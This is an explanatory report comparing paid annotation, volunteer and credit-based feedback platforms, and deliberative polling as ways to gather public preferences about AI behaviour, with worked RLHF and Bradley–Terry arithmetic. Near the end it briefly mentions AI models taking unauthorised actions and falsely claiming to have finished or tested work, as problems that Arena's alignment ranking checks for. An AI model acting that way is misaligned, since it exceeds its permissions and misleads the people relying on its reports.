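# Paid annotation, crowdfunded feedback and deliberative polling: three ways of gathering public preferences about AI

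## What are the three ways of asking the public about AI?

Paid annotation, crowdfunded feedback and deliberative polling are three ways to find out what people want from artificial intelligence (AI). In paid annotation, a company pays people to judge what an AI system writes. In crowdfunded feedback, users and volunteers give their judgements without pay. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of the public, let its members study and discuss the issue, then survey them again. All three are forms of elicitation, meaning any procedure that gets people to state or reveal their preferences.

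Developers need such judgements because nobody can fully specify how a chatbot should behave. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at defining it formally. So developers ask people to judge finished answers.

Developers mainly use those verdicts to train a model, adjusting it until it produces more of what people approved of. They also use them to rank models. *Modeling human preference*, a page from the annotation company Toloka, describes how annotators judged pairs of answers to everyday questions, such as how to look after a wooden table, so that the team could compare five models from the Llama, Claude and GPT families.

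Public judgement can also inform company or government rules. One company's rules are in OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 people draft principles for an AI system, according to Tech Policy Press' *Let the public govern AI*. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event at which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which covers algorithms that make decisions about people, not chatbots. Writing a rule takes far fewer judgements than training does, but they have to be about a general principle rather than one particular text.

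Language models can't yet replace asking people what they think, although simulating the public would be much cheaper. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 answered three surveys as the "digital twins" of American respondents. Its results differed from the human ones by 12 percentage points on average, and by 16 among Republicans and people who lean Republican. An error of 12 points can turn a 56% majority into a 44% minority. Pew ran the model on a low reasoning setting, so a stronger set-up might do better. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tests simulated discussion against a real 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The researchers built 498 AI agents per model from real survey records, but the agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions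 changed. Letting the agents debate did not reliably bring them closer to the real panel than having each one reason alone.

### The three methods

In paid annotation, people called annotators judge AI outputs for a wage or fee, usually through a vendor and under the buyer's instructions. They may compare, rank or score answers, or write better ones. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) reports that research teams have found annotators through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks; the freelancing site Upwork; and data vendors such as Scale AI. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, doing this well costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data. Outsiders therefore know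 the method mostly from what companies have chosen to publish.

Crowdfunded feedback is judgement by users or volunteers who get no wage. The work is instead supported by their own time, free access to a model, credits or pooled money. Sotiropoulos (2025) and four co-authors, for instance, propose an open scheme in which contributors earn points. Another example is Rapidata, a company that places its questions inside other firms' phone apps. According to VentureBeat's *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days*, someone playing a mobile game can choose between watching an advert and spending a few seconds giving feedback on an AI model. This is a borderline case, but it counts as crowdfunded feedback because the player earns no money.

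Most authors call unpaid public feedback "crowdsourced", but that word also covers paid workers on Mechanical Turk, so it hides whether participants are paid. Who bears the cost strongly affects who takes part and what they try to do. An annotator who wants more work has a reason to give the answer the buyer wants. A volunteer doesn't, but also has no reason to stay once the task gets dull, and the people who do stay may be unusual. "Crowdfunded" in its everyday sense would mean that the public donates money to pay for the feedback. A single search found no such project, which is weak evidence that none exists.

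A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive a balanced briefing, discuss the issue in moderated small groups and question experts. The political scientist James Fishkin devised it in 1988 to address a weakness of ordinary polls. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), for example, reported a September 2026 poll in which half of the voters surveyed said AI is moving too fast. A legislator can learn something about the public mood from that result, but very little about which law to pass. Most respondents also have no reason to study the issue before answering, since one person's view will hardly change the outcome. Social scientists call this "rational ignorance".

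In deliberative polling, as described in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, researchers first poll a sample, then send its members briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators and agree on questions, which they put to competing experts. They then answer the original survey again. Their opinions can change substantially. At a 2009 event in Poznań, Poland, on the future of a football stadium, the share who wanted the city to finance the stadium fell from 27% to 7%.

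A shift like that could have other causes, such as a news story from the same week. To account for this, researchers use a control group of people who answer the same surveys but do not deliberate. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a poll about chatbots with 1,545 participants in four countries and a control group of 1,108. Meta commissioned the poll, and Democracy Technologies called the collaboration the first deliberative poll that a private company had initiated to collect opinions relevant to its own products. Even in a well-run poll, participants are limited to options that somebody wrote beforehand, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes. Meta's forum had 38 proposals.

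### One question, put three ways

The three methods are easiest to compare on a single question. One that is hard enough to be useful is whether a chatbot should give its own opinion on a contested political issue when a user asks for it.

In paid annotation, an annotator would see a user's question, such as one about abortion, and two answers. One answer would take a side and the other would lay out the arguments, and the annotator would mark which better follows the written guidelines. In crowdfunded feedback, a user would ask a chatbot about abortion out of curiosity, get two answers and click on the one she liked. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people would say how much they agree that "chatbots should give their own opinion on contested political issues when users ask", before and after a weekend of hearing the case for and against.

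Only the deliberative poll asks people directly how AI should behave. Annotators and users compare two pieces of text, and the developer has to infer a rule from thousands of these choices. A user may have chosen an answer that took a side because it was shorter or because she agreed with it. Poll participants endorse a principle, but they may not see what a chatbot that followed it would write.

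OpenAI has already answered this question. It says its models should be objective by default and avoid steering users with an agenda, and TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* cites a section of the Model Spec titled "Assume an objective point of view". Meta's forum did not include this question. Its closest topics were which perspectives a chatbot should draw on and whether it may discuss things some people find offensive.

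### From comparisons to scores

An annotator's choice of the better of two answers is called a pairwise comparison. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a model on human judgements, uses these comparisons. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks RLHF into four steps. First, annotators rank outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, the developer combines the judgements where several annotators have judged the same output. Third, the developer uses the results to build a reward model, a second model that scores answers by how much it predicts people would prefer them. Fourth, the developer trains the chatbot towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is needed because no company could pay people to read every answer that a chatbot produces during training.

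To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that dates from 1952. If answer A has the score a and answer B has the score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. If 60% of annotators prefer an answer that lays out the arguments on abortion to one that takes a side, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, and the matching gap in scores is ln 1.5, about 0.41. Leaderboards that rank whole AI models often show this gap on the Elo scale, which comes from chess, as 400 × log₁₀ 1.5, or about 70 points. With a 70-point lead, people still prefer the lower-scoring model four times in ten.

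Only gaps between scores matter, and gaps add up. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the formula puts A ahead of C by 0.81 and predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. A fairly sparse set of comparisons can therefore produce a complete ranking. But the developer has to assume that everything people care about fits on a single scale. The lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* objects that one number then has to stand for helpfulness, honesty and much else.

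In practice, developers fit the reward model by penalising its bad predictions. The penalty for each choice is ln(1 + exp(−g)), where g is the score of the answer the annotator chose minus the score of the one she rejected. The penalty is 0.51 if the model scored the chosen answer 0.41 higher than the rejected one, and 0.92 if it scored it 0.41 lower. When 60 out of 100 annotators choose A, the gap that gives the smallest total penalty is again 0.41.

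What the last step does with that gap depends on how hard the developer pushes. Training rewards high scores and charges a price for drifting away from the original model, and Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result as a formula: the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(βr), where r is the score and β is the strength of the push. Take a chatbot that started out equally likely to lay out the arguments or to take a side, and had no other options. With β at 1, it ends up laying out the arguments 60% of the time, just as the annotators were split. With β at 10, it does so about 98% of the time. A modest majority among annotators can become something close to a fixed rule, and the 40% who disagreed all but vanish from the chatbot's behaviour. (How to combine conflicting judgements fairly is a problem of its own.)

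### What gives the answers their weight

Coyne argues that whether the developer may overrule those 60% when it thinks they are wrong depends on the annotators' role, which developers seldom specify. If the annotators are *extending* the designers' own judgement to cases that the designers have no time for, the designers can overrule them freely. If they are supplying *evidence*, either about a fact or about what a community believes, ignoring them would be irrational, though other evidence could outweigh theirs. If they hold *authority*, their decision gives the developer a reason to act because of who they are, roughly as a vote in a legislature does, whether or not they got the answer right.

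The wording of a task often shows which role respondents have. People asked "Which answer best fits company policy?" are extending the company's own judgment. People asked "Would most people find this answer biased?" are providing evidence about what the public thinks. People asked "Should the system be able to give this answer at all?" are close to making the decision themselves.

Paid annotation most easily counts as extension. Coyne cites OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. The researchers said outright that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they counted it against applicants for the annotation work if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Paid annotators can also supply evidence. In a paper from the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant,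 and did not filter them by agreement. Annotators cannot supply authority when the buyer selects them for agreeing with it, because that selection removes the independence that authority requires.

Crowdfunded feedback is harder to classify. Users who get no guidelines express their own preferences rather than applying someone else's judgement. Their clicks are good evidence for a developer who wants to please those same users. But because the participants selected themselves, their clicks are much weaker evidence about the general public, and they can hardly claim to speak for anyone else.

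The deliberative poll has the best claim to authority, but that claim is incomplete. Coyne says the group must be a random or representative selection of the population, which a deliberative poll aims for, and the developer must consent to the group's authority over it. To the objection that a company which pays for the exercise and writes the questions will never really be under anyone's authority, Coyne replies that a company could keep its distance, as governments do after setting up independent agencies. That does not show that any company has done so. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, wrote that Meta was publishing its forum's results so that companies, researchers and governments could benefit from them. Meta remained free to disregard the findings it shared, so on those terms the participants supplied evidence about considered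 public opinion but had no authority over the company.

Developers do not owe the public a vote on everything. Coyne thinks a company may set its chatbot's tone of voice to its own taste, since the chatbot is its product. He recommends giving the public authority over how the chatbot handles political controversy, because reasonable people continue to disagree and the choice affects all of them. He also warns against claiming a role for the public that the method cannot support. If a company says the public chose how its chatbot handles politics, but its own staff wrote the guidelines and dropped the annotators who dissented, it appears to share the blame for the result with the public, even though nearly all of the blame is still the company's.

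## How does paid annotation work?

The chipmaker NVIDIA has published enough about its annotation process for an outsider to follow it from start to finish. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released about 40,000 pairwise comparisons for training reward models, along with the guidelines, vendors' names and filtering rules.

### From the order to the judgement

The developer first chooses the material. NVIDIA's team took prompts, the messages that users type to a chatbot, from two public collections of real conversations. They got answers to each prompt from two models out of a pool of 17, and removed unsafe or offensive material before annotators saw it.

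Next, a vendor finds the annotators. Scale AI recruited and managed those for general questions, science and code, and a company called Translated did the same for 13 languages other than English. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, coders needed to have worked as software engineers, and language annotators had to be fluent. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part.

Some developers screen annotators for more than qualifications. OpenAI's InstructGPT team looked for agreement, while Anthropic's 2022 team picked the Mechanical Turk workers who completed the most work, as Chalkidis (2025) reports in *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what large developers have published about the process.

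The annotators then work from written guidelines. NVIDIA's begin with reasons to skip a task, such as a prompt that contains someone's personal data or asks for medical, legal or financial advice. If none applies, annotators score each of the two answers on five five-point scales, starting with correctness and completeness, and write a justification before comparing the answers. They may use a search engine but not a chatbot.

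Suppose an annotator is given the prompt "Is abortion wrong?" and two answers. Answer 1 lays out the arguments and answer 2 takes a side. She picks a grade from −3 (answer 1 is much better) to +3 (answer 2 is much better). The scale has no zero, so she can't rate the answers as equal, but she can mark both as invalid. If she thinks answer 1 is better, but not much better, she enters −2 and explains why in a sentence or two. She would probably skip the prompt "Should I have an abortion?" as a request for medical advice.

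Other developers ask annotators to rank several answers. Chalkidis reports that OpenAI's 2022 annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of n answers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. The annotator has more to read, but the developer gets many more comparisons from each prompt.

### Checking the work

Annotators who want to earn more per hour have a reason to hurry. One common safeguard is the gold question, an item with a known answer that the buyer mixes in with the rest. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tested this with 90 annotators on Prolific, a site that recruits paid participants for research. Each annotator judged nine pairs, two of them gold, and earned a bonus for getting both right. On the other seven pairs, annotators who earned the bonus matched the preferences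 recorded in an existing dataset more often, on average, than those who didn't. This is a sensible test of accuracy only if the recorded preferences were correct in some sense.

Another safeguard is to have several people judge the same pair of answers. NVIDIA used three to five, and dropped the pair if any of them marked the answers as invalid. Otherwise it kept the three scores closest together, and dropped the pair if those were more than two points apart. It then averaged the three scores and rounded the result to a whole number. Zero counted as a tie, and NVIDIA left ties out of the reward model's training.

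If five annotators gave the abortion pair −2, −2, −1, +2 and +3, the team would keep −2, −2 and −1, average them to get −1.67, and round that to −2. The final score is the same as if all five had preferred the answer that lays out the arguments. If only three people had judged the pair and given it −2, +1 and +2, the team would have discarded it. Wang and colleagues explain that such a wide spread suggests the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had overlooked something.

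The data left after this filter looks very consistent. Wang and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.89 (weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), which they attribute partly to the filtering. The score is therefore a poor measure of how much the annotators disagreed before filtering.

The vendor may matter too. Scale AI's annotators tended to call one answer "better", while Translated's more often said "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trains its workers, openly or not, to give firmer verdicts. They also note that the prompts in other languages may have been easier, which would make the answers more alike.

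The surviving comparisons are then used to train the reward model. NVIDIA's best reward model picked the better answer 82.4% of the time on RM-Bench, a standard test, about ten points above the previous record. RM-Bench covers chat, safety, mathematics and code, so a high score is no evidence that a reward model handles political disagreement well. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that nobody has a clear account of how annotation quality affects the finished model's performance. That makes it hard for a buyer to know how much checking is enough.

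### The buyer's rubric or the annotator's opinion

Whether this filtering is a good idea depends on what the buyer asked for. If the rubric, a list of criteria for judging an answer, requires a chatbot to stay neutral on contested political issues, then the answer that lays out the arguments on abortion follows it better. An annotator who rates the other answer higher has made a mistake, or the rubric is badly written, which the buyer would also want to know. Annotators are all applying the same standard, so disagreement is mostly error and it makes sense to remove it.

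If the buyer instead asks "Which answer would you rather get?", an annotator who disagrees with the others hasn't made a mistake. She may want the chatbot to take a side, for example. Her disagreement is part of what the buyer paid to learn, but the same filter deletes it.

The 60% majority for laying out the arguments should give a gap in scores of 0.41. If the developer instead has five people judge each of many similar pairs and keeps only the majority verdict, the majority will favour laying out the arguments in 68% of the pairs, and the gap grows to 0.77. With 25 people per pair, the figures are 85% and 1.7. NVIDIA's rule has this effect when opinion splits into two tight camps. Adding annotators makes the result less faithful to the actual split, even though it would make the result more reliable if there were a right answer.

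Developers sometimes mix the two kinds of task. Anthropic's 2022 team left "helpful" undefined, which came close to asking workers for their opinions. But according to Chalkidis, the team still discarded every comparison in which the worker had expressed only the weakest preference. Some of those were probably careless clicks, but others will have come from workers who found the choice close.

### Paying people for their own opinion

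Meta's Community Alignment dataset shows how a developer can collect opinions and preserve the disagreement among them. To build it, Zhang, Milli and colleagues hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026). The vendor set pay at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The median annotator made 67 comparisons over 26 conversations, and the whole group made 233,319.

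The instructions told annotators to follow their own preferences rather than a rubric: "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." Annotators saw four answers at a time and chose the one they liked best. They started with prompts that Meta supplied and then wrote their own. Meta's prompts avoided politics because the team had told the model that wrote them to do so. The abortion question would therefore come up only if an annotator raised it, though the instructions invited annotators to discuss things that mattered to them, including politics and religion.

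Since no choice could be wrong, the team checked whether annotators were paying attention. About 9% of the tasks in the training phase were tests in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt. In one, the user wanted an essay for a school science project, and the three irrelevant answers concerned a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. The team removed anyone who failed two such tests. Annotators also had to explain some of their choices in writing, and auditors graded the explanations. Auditors could recognize a lazy explanation without having a view on the choice. In all, the team removed more than 350 people.

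For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, and the team published each person's choice rather than an average. This lets other researchers see how opinion divided on each of these prompts, which is impossible with a dataset that records only one verdict per pair.

Annotators wrote their explanations in English so that the vendor's managers could audit them across all five countries. This excluded people who do not know English, which is one reason the annotators did not match the make-up of their countries, even after a second round of recruitment aimed at missing groups.

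### Answers that annotators never see

Careful instructions don't help if annotators are given a poor selection of answers to choose from. Zhang and colleagues built the dataset because they suspected that AI models all give much the same answers, and they began by measuring how far those answers differ from what people want.

They surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60 and chose among four answers to each. One was the default answer of Llama, Meta's own model. The team selected the other three to express different values, mostly along two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One scale runs from traditional values (religion, family, respect for authority) to secular ones. The other runs from "survival"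 values (economic and physical security) to "self-expression" values (individual freedom and a say in decisions). For example, a user struggling with a loss might get an answer that draws comfort from faith or one that says healing takes time.

People within each country differed widely on both scales, but when 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all favored secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of the people surveyed scored at or above the lowest-scoring model on both scales. Developers usually get candidate answers by sampling the same model several times. When the team sampled sets of four answers from each model, on average only 15% of the sets contained at least one traditional answer, and 30% contained at least one that expressed survival values.

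The 41% probably overstates the mismatch, because it leaves out every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random. Zhang and colleagues excluded those cases because the default usually gave people a second secular or self-expression answer to pick from, which tilted the results. That is a fair reason, but the default was still popular with Americans, who chose it more often than the three alternatives combined. Even with the default included, a sizeable share of people in every country leaned towards survival values. The newest Claude model tested dates from February 2025, and later models may vary more.

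Annotators can't express a preference for an answer they are never shown. If both answers to a question about abortion lay out the arguments without taking a side, an annotator who wants the chatbot to take one can only pick the answer that lays them out better. Suppose the reward model scores each answer on its other qualities and adds an amount w if the answer takes a side. When neither answer takes a side, w appears in neither score, and when both do, it cancels out of the difference between them. The developer can't learn anything about w from such comparisons, however many it buys.

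Zhang and colleagues tested this by trying to train Llama models towards particular values. They used the prompts of PRISM, an earlier dataset with 1,500 annotators, and had another model, GPT-4o, play an annotator who always chose the more traditional answer. The clearest results came from a method that trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. When the candidate answers were sampled from one model, a small Llama model gave more traditional answers than the original 49% of the time, about the same as if the training had taught it nothing. When they came from 21 models, the figure was 56%.

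It rose to 81% when the team had a single model write all four answers together and told it that they should "represent diverse values". So the models could write traditional answers, but seldom did so unprompted. The Community Alignment annotators mostly saw answers produced this way. Their choices were still limited to the differences Llama produced when asked for diverse values, so the method doesn't help an annotator whose preference isn't reflected in any of the answers.

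### Why developers pay for it

Developers use paid annotation partly because it is fast. Meta's annotators worked in two rounds of 26 and 19 days in 2025 and produced about 5,200 comparisons a day. Paid annotation also lets a developer choose who gives feedback and what they assess. NVIDIA could require software engineers for the coding tasks and tell them to check whether the code had enough comments. Meta could ask its vendor for more people from the groups it had missed.

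Paid annotation also produces data that can be used directly to train a reward model, because each result is a pair of answers with a choice between them. By contrast, if a deliberative poll finds that the public wants chatbots to stay neutral on abortion, somebody still has to turn that finding into examples of neutral and partisan answers before a model can learn from it.

### The trade in 2025 and 2026

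In 2022, Mechanical Turk workers could still tell a good chatbot answer from a bad one, but developers now increasingly hire professionals. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes how platforms such as Mercor place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies. The $400 is an advertised rate for attorneys, so it is a poor guide to what most annotators earn.

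A Chinese-language feature by 科技迷M (2026) attributes the change to the limits of training on simple ratings, which had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were not reliable enough to be useful. Software was the exception, because a computer can test code by running it. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advert, so AI companies began paying professionals to write one. The feature follows a Mercor worker on a project where several hundred people invented questions for a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours. Mercor, founded in 2023, says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

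These annotators write the rubric as well as apply it, which gives them more influence than annotators who only pick the better of two answers. But developers want them for their expertise. A developer can use a lawyer's view of what makes a good contract to improve a product, but will learn almost nothing from it about what the public wants from AI.

As paid annotation has grown, developers have published less about it. Chalkidis examined the documentation for six model families from five companies. For InstructGPT, OpenAI reported using about 40 contractors and described where it found them and what guidelines they followed. Chalkidis found nothing comparable for GPT-4 or its successors. Since Claude 3, Anthropic has referred to "several data work platforms" without naming them.

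*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) grades AI companies on 100 questions. One question covers how a developer's data workers are paid, where they live and what protections they have. The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed both the questions and the list of companies between the two years, so the averages aren't strictly comparable, but most companies graded in both years also scored lower.

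Much of what outsiders know about vendors and their clients therefore comes from journalists and lawsuits. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, which draws on reporting by New York Magazine, names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that hired Mercor. Mercor's workers did not know whose AI they were training. This secrecy may improve the data, since annotators can't flatter a client they can't identify, but it also keeps them from refusing to work for a particular company.

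Vendors and workers describe the conditions very differently, and both have an interest in how those conditions are seen. In statements reported by Wang and colleagues, Scale AI says its pay is fair and accounts for skill and local living costs, and Translated says its active annotators earn at least the local minimum wage. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the trade union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, lists low wages, unpaid training, time spent waiting for work and unclear evaluation standards.

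Better-paid specialist work has problems too. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, one worker said that her client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, withheld pay for tasks that ran over and tripled the number of people competing for the work. Contractors have also accused Mercor of firing them and then offering them another project at a much lower rate, according to Futurism. Such conditions can also affect annotators' judgements, because someone who loses pay for exceeding the time limit has little reason to look up whether an answer is true.

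After a data breach in 2026, Mercor's workers and others brought at least seven class actions against the company, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that Mercor monitored its contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. Meta paused its work with the company while it investigated the breach.

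A separate case concerns whether annotators are really freelancers. *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* (Morse, 2026) reports on a proposed class action in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs allege that a recruiter of AI trainers misclassified thousands of students and others as independent contractors while controlling their assignments, pay and how they worked. Vendors would find it hard to answer such claims by giving up control over the work, because that control is a large part of what developers pay for.

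## How does crowdfunded feedback work?

A platform that pays no wage has to give people some other reason to take part. OpenAssistant relied on volunteers who wanted to help build an open chatbot, Arena lets people use AI models for free, and Yupp gave its users credits. OpenAssistant has since finished its work, and Yupp closed within a year of its launch. Investors now value Arena at $3.1 billion.

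### Donated time

In 2023, companies that had good human feedback data mostly kept it to themselves. OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to create a public alternative. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting dataset, which contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. More than 13,500 volunteers contributed. People wrote all but 8,576 of the messages, including most of the chatbot's replies.

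The project's website broke each conversation into small jobs, so that a volunteer could finish at least one in five minutes. One volunteer wrote an opening prompt, and several others checked it for spam or anything that broke the guidelines. If it passed, more volunteers added replies, some as the assistant and some as the user. Others labelled the replies for qualities such as politeness and humour. When a message had several assistant replies, volunteers also ranked them from best to worst.

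Three OpenAssistant volunteers might each answer the prompt "Is abortion wrong?", two by laying out the arguments and one by taking a side. Other volunteers would then rank the three answers. Because volunteers could write the answer they wanted to see, a view that AI models seldom express could still get into the data, whereas Meta's paid annotators could only choose among answers that Llama had written.

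Volunteers' rankings often conflicted, and majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose nine people rank answers A, B and C. Seven prefer A to B, six prefer B to C, and five prefer C to A. OpenAssistant combined the rankings with a variant of a voting rule devised by the economist Nicolaus Tideman. The standard rule accepts the largest majority first, then the next largest, and skips any that contradicts those already accepted. In this example, it accepts A over B and B over C, skips C over A, and ranks A first.

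The site couldn't dock volunteers' pay, so it awarded them points. Harder jobs, such as writing an assistant's reply, earned more. A large part of the reward came later and depended on how other volunteers judged the work. A reply gained points if they ranked it highly and lost points if they voted it down or marked it as spam. The points counted towards daily, weekly and monthly leaderboards. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which listed the users who had received the most complaints.

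This is a good way to catch spam, but on a question like abortion it rewards people for writing what the other volunteers want to read, and the volunteers had a lot in common. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89.1% were men and the median age was 26, though these figures are rough because the survey reached only people who were active on the project's chat server. The website's records also show that a small number of very active users contributed a large share of the data.

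Volunteers also preferred some jobs to others. An employer would have assigned people to write replies, but so many volunteers wanted to write opening prompts that the organisers held a lottery to decide which prompts to continue. Of the 66,497 conversations in the dataset, 52,159 (78%) are single prompts still waiting in the lottery, and only 10,968 are complete.

Models trained on the data still generally did better on standard tests than the models they started from, but the volunteers' rankings helped less than their writing did. After RLHF, one Llama model rose from 979 to 1,068 on an Elo-style chat ranking where ChatGPT scored 1,110, but its success rate on a coding test fell from 20% to 15%. Köpf and colleagues suspect the rankings helped less partly because volunteers had ranked answers written by people, while the reward model had to score answers written by a chatbot.

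The project relied on donated resources as well as unpaid labour. Redmond AI provided the computing power for training, and Stability AI and Hugging Face provided the resources to run the models. The organisers later declared the project complete, and the dataset remains free to use.

People can also donate their everyday conversations with chatbots. ShareLM, a browser extension released in 2024, lets people add their chats with various chatbots to a public collection. Users can rate a whole conversation or a single answer, and can delete anything private before it leaves their computer. These chats are closer to everyday use than prompts written for a project. Users need the option to delete private material, but it probably keeps some of the most revealing conversations out of the collection. For example, a woman who has asked a chatbot whether she should have an abortion may well delete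 that conversation and share only more mundane ones.

### Free access

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena and shortened its name in January 2026. Arena lets visitors use leading AI models for free and asks for their opinions in return.

A visitor to Arena begins a "battle" by writing a prompt. The site passes it to two models and shows her both answers without naming the models. She can vote for either answer, call it a tie, reject both or leave without voting. The site reveals the names after she votes, according to Wikipedia's *Arena (AI platform)*. Visitors can also compare models they choose by name, but LMArena says it leaves those votes out of its rankings because the models are not anonymous.

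Arena adds the vote to its record and uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the record into scores. If model X leads model Y by 70 points, X should win about 60% of their battles. A win for Y is therefore more surprising than a win for X, and it narrows the gap between their scores about 1.5 times as much as a win for X widens it (0.6 against 0.4).

Ranking similar models takes many votes. If two models' true scores are ten points apart, the better one wins only 51.4% of the time. Arena would need about 4,600 direct battles between them to distinguish that rate from a coin toss at the usual 95% confidence level. Battles against other models also help, since each model's score depends on all the battles.

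Arena has the traffic for this. LMArena says that its users have judged "tens of millions" of battles between more than 400 models. The project had one million monthly visitors when it became a company, McKay reports in *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. Arena now claims tens of millions, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. These are the company's own figures, and not every visitor necessarily votes.

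LMArena argues that unpaid votes are better because people vote out of interest and on questions they care about. It also says it attracts experts whom labelling firms could not hire. The argument is fairly convincing about the prompts. About 70% of each month's prompts are new, so a developer can't prepare a model for them in advance, and nobody had to invent them to fill a quota. The argument is less convincing about the votes, because people often ask a chatbot questions they can't answer themselves, and an Arena visitor has no particular reason to check which of two confident replies is true. NVIDIA's paid annotators had to score correctness separately and explain their choice in writing.

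Arena chooses which models answer the questions visitors ask. It shows new models more often to collect data on them quickly, and popular ones more often because visitors like them. Developers can also test unreleased models on Arena under code names. Arena adds a model to the public leaderboard only after its release, which has raised concerns about selective reporting.

In September 2025, LMArena introduced AI Evaluations, a paid service for AI developers and other companies. The service's annualized revenue reached about $30 million within months, according to The Next Web's *Who decides the best AI?* (2026), and $100 million by June 2026, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Investors put $100 million into the company at the start, $150 million in January 2026 and $200 million in October, in a round that valued it at $3.1 billion.

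Arena therefore sells evaluations to some of the companies it ranks, much as bond-rating agencies usually charge the borrowers they rate. Arena has a strong reason to stay neutral, because developers would have little use for a ranking nobody trusted, and LMArena promised neutrality when it became a company. But its customers include AI developers with an interest in the result, while the voters pay nothing and have no comparable leverage. Although this isn't evidence that Arena has favoured a customer, it does mean that outsiders need access to the data so they can check the rankings.

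*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the company now measures factual accuracy and how well models carry out longer tasks, as well as preference. UA.News describes a new alignment ranking that looks for problems such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. A visitor choosing between two answers could easily miss these. For example, an answer that falsely claims some code has been tested may well look like the better one.

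### Credits and points

Yupp tried to buy the same kind of judgement. It launched in June 2025 with $33 million from investors led by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025) explains that a user typed a prompt, got answers from two or more of some 500 models, and told Yupp which she preferred and why. Users spent credits on prompts and earned them by giving feedback, with more for feedback that Yupp judged to be better. Yupp planned to sell AI developers what it learned.

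When Yupp launched, SiliconANGLE reported that users could exchange their credits for cryptocurrency or ordinary currency. But Nico writes in *Paid to use AI*, a newsletter article about the company's failure, that the cash-out option came later in 2025 and that only some users had it. For those users, Yupp was close to paid annotation, although nobody had hired them or told them what to ask.

Credits have some of the same problems as wages. A user who has run out of credits has an incentive to rate answers quickly, whether or not she has read them. Rewarding quality should discourage that, but the platform then has to define good feedback when there is no right answer. If it rewards agreement with other users, someone with an unusual opinion earns less for reporting it honestly. Grading users' explanations instead, as Meta's auditors did, avoids this problem but takes more work.

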